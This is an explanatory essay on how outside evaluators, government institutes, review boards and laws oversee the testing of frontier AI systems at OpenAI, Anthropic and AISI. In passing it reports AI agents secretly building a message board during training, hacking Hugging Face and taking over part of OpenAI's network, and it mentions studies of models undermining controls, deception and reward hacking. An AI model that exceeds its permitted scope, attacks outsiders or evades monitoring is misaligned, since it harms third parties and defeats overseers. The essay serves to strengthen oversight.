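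How long inspectors should spend at a developer depends on how quickly it changes its systems. AI companies change theirs constantly, so Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent presence, as in some other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the US banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Resident inspectors can also make unannounced checks, as food and nuclear inspectors do, because the company doesn't have to arrange passes and laptops first.

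Expertise is harder to define, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement. However, checking whether a test is safe is easier than checking whether a model is aligned. A good security engineer can establish whether a sandbox has an open internet connection or whether anyone is watching a run.

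An evaluator's financial independence depends on job prospects as well as fees. Evaluators who hope to work for the developer later may soften their findings, so regulators of banks, nuclear plants and auditors use cooling-off periods before such moves. Charnock and colleagues want similar rules for AI, but they oppose excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the necessary skills.

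They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it dislikes, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Announcing only that a review took place could be worse than saying nothing if people assumed the company had passed.

Of the powers overseers need, AI companies have done least to provide the power to stop a test. American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Charnock and colleagues propose a weaker system for AI, in which evaluators would report serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. That could get a bad policy changed, but it would usually be too slow to stop an attack that unfolds within hours, like the one on Hugging Face.

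### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After that attack, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. They originally had two days on site at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they said the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

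Six days was still very short. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI models. METR says this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy.

The investigators also could not query the research model behind most of the attack or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

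OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message board, which agents had built during training in May, and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's network. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

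OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

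#### The charge that METR is not independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to AI companies, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. The essay is about Anthropic, but the same ties raise doubts about METR's work at OpenAI.

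The three investigators also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI.

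That is a serious weakness, but there is little sign that it distorted the main findings. METR twice told OpenAI that its data raised problems, and METR's published account of the agents' main motive differed from OpenAI's. The narrow scope did more damage. OpenAI had not asked the investigators to examine how it responded to the warnings, so even impartial investigators could not have said whether its managers were at fault.

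### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to an investigation of its four incidents that is broader than the OpenAI investigation. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. The wider access is important because it could let METR find out who knew about the faulty exercises and why nobody was watching them.

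METR appears not to have published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026. Its two reviews of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, give some idea of how much METR can disclose. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them.

METR was free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

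According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what METR concluded, but they have to trust its reading of evidence that often had several plausible interpretations.

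Redactions on this scale would be harder to justify in a report on the safety of a test. A company may need to keep a weakness in a sandbox secret until it has fixed the problem, but it could hardly claim that the lack of live monitoring during a run is a trade secret.

### Embedded assessors

An investigation after an accident comes too late to prevent it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access.

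#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In his September proposal, Amodei said redactions could cover security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other parties' confidential information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

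Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Yet it is paying its own evaluator, Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that one client's fees are unlikely to matter much to it as a whole, but they may matter more to the team that does the work and wants the contract renewed. A fund that all developers paid into, with someone other than the developers choosing the evaluators, would remove much of that pressure.

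#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with different jobs:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look at whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
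- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

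None of the four has the main job of checking whether OpenAI's hacking tests are properly contained, although METR has provisionally agreed to assess the company's monitors. This gap is surprising after July. Charnock and colleagues had recommended that embedded assessors test developers' sandboxes and other controls on agents, but in September they knew of nobody who had tried it.

#### What each company can keep out of a report

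OpenAI can limit a report in more ways than Anthropic has announced for METR. It can ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before they become public. A delay is reasonable if it has a deadline, for the same reasons as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its report.

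Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it could also hide the most useful evidence. If an employee had told an assessor in June that on-call staff had found a message board and let the run continue, the assessor would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof to publish it.

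NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they lack employee-level access, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI decides what each assessor needs to see, whereas an employee doing similar work could follow an unexpected problem into another part of the company. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still widen access.

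### Overseers that run tests themselves

A government institute avoids some of these problems because taxpayers fund it. Britain's AISI also has technical staff who can test models with their filters off, and it has published results that embarrassed the companies involved.

But AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, rely on developers to give them unreleased models voluntarily. An institute that upset a company might lose early access to that company's next model, which is much the same pressure METR described. Voluntary reviews can also give a flattering picture, because a developer may be more willing to agree to one when it expects a good result.

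Nobody outside AISI had to approve the test involved in its July incident. AISI designed the test, judged its risks acceptable and was responsible for monitoring it. Being a public body did not make the exercise safe, so a different public body should review AISI's riskiest tests in advance. The National Cyber Security Centre would be an obvious choice, since it has already helped AISI reassess the design of these tests.

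METR, which also tests agents, said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller account (METR, 2026). It also disclosed two security incidents involving human attackers. In March they stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they learn more of the companies' secrets, so they need outside checks on their security as well.

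### Internal review boards

A company could also set up a board to approve risky tests before they start, much as a hospital ethics committee approves research on patients. Its members would know the company's systems and could see everything without a confidentiality agreement. They could ask why a test needs internet access and who will monitor it at night, and refuse permission if the answers were poor, which an embedded assessor who arrives after the test has begun cannot do.

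The board's obvious weakness is that its members work for the company. Marcus quotes an exchange in which OpenAI executives put speed first. A board that reported to those executives would have struggled to cause a delay.

Companies already have senior bodies that could support such a board. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A review board could reasonably appeal to these bodies if managers overruled it, but they would be badly placed to examine every exercise. The review board would also need to hear about problems during a test. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board when they handled the July breakdown, and a committee that had approved the original plan might not have known either.

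At least one member of the board that approves tests should come from outside the company and have the right to report a disputed decision to the company's directors. Otherwise the board's review could become a formality, with the same people approving their colleagues' tests every week.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, laws do more to make companies test their models than to make the tests safe.

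The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The security requirement should make it harder to steal a model during a test, but it does not directly address the risk that an agent will attack someone else's computers.

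California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report, every three months by default, on the catastrophic risks of using models internally. These reports matter for testing because they cover models that a company never releases. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", a narrow category that mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. That exception makes sense for a harmless simulation, but a better law would require a report whenever a test affects an outsider, whatever the test's purpose.

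Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to verify their compliance. An annual audit may reveal that a company ignored its written procedures, but it will reveal an unsafe test only if those procedures cover testing, and probably months after the test.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

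- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

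The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the test itself. Government evaluators could see a dangerous test while it was running, and liability would give a company a financial reason to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, comes too late to make earlier tests safe, and would not have applied to the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

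Companies have also voluntarily promised the US government more oversight. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its programme fulfils its commitments under the accord. The pledge gave evaluators access, but a company that breaks it would face mainly bad publicity.

### The power to stop a test

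There are good reasons to limit an outside observer's power to halt tests, but not to withhold it completely. If an observer could halt any test at any time, a false alarm might waste days of computing, and a cautious observer would have little to gain from letting a questionable run continue. Developers might also respond by giving observers less access.

One compromise is to let an embedded assessor pause a test for up to a day if an agent may have gone outside its permitted scope. The company could restart the test after giving written reasons, and the assessor could take a disagreement to the board or a regulator. Such a pause would have been valuable on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's staff let the run continue despite the message board.

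The assessor would need to receive the company's alarms as they happened and have someone available at night. Six people could just about manage that, but they would have little time for anything else. The power should therefore apply only to the few tests that could seriously harm outsiders.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's incident investigation at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | AISI |
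|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | Wider transcripts, and staff who can share secrets | Similar to an employee's | Resources chosen for each assessment | Unreleased models, if developers agree |
| **Time** | Six days | Eight weeks, extendable | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Varies by test |
| **Expertise** | Three specialists, helped by AI | METR specialists | Six METR specialists | Four specialist organisations | Government specialists |
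| **Money** | No fee, but free computing credits | No fee under METR's usual policy | No fee under METR's usual policy | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Public funding |
| **Publishing** | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No findings published so far | No veto, but some redactions | Redactions, possible delays and, for Apollo, limits on using staff conversations | Publishes its own reports |
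| **Stopping a test** | No, it began after the attack | No, it began after the incidents | No power announced | No power announced | Only its own tests |
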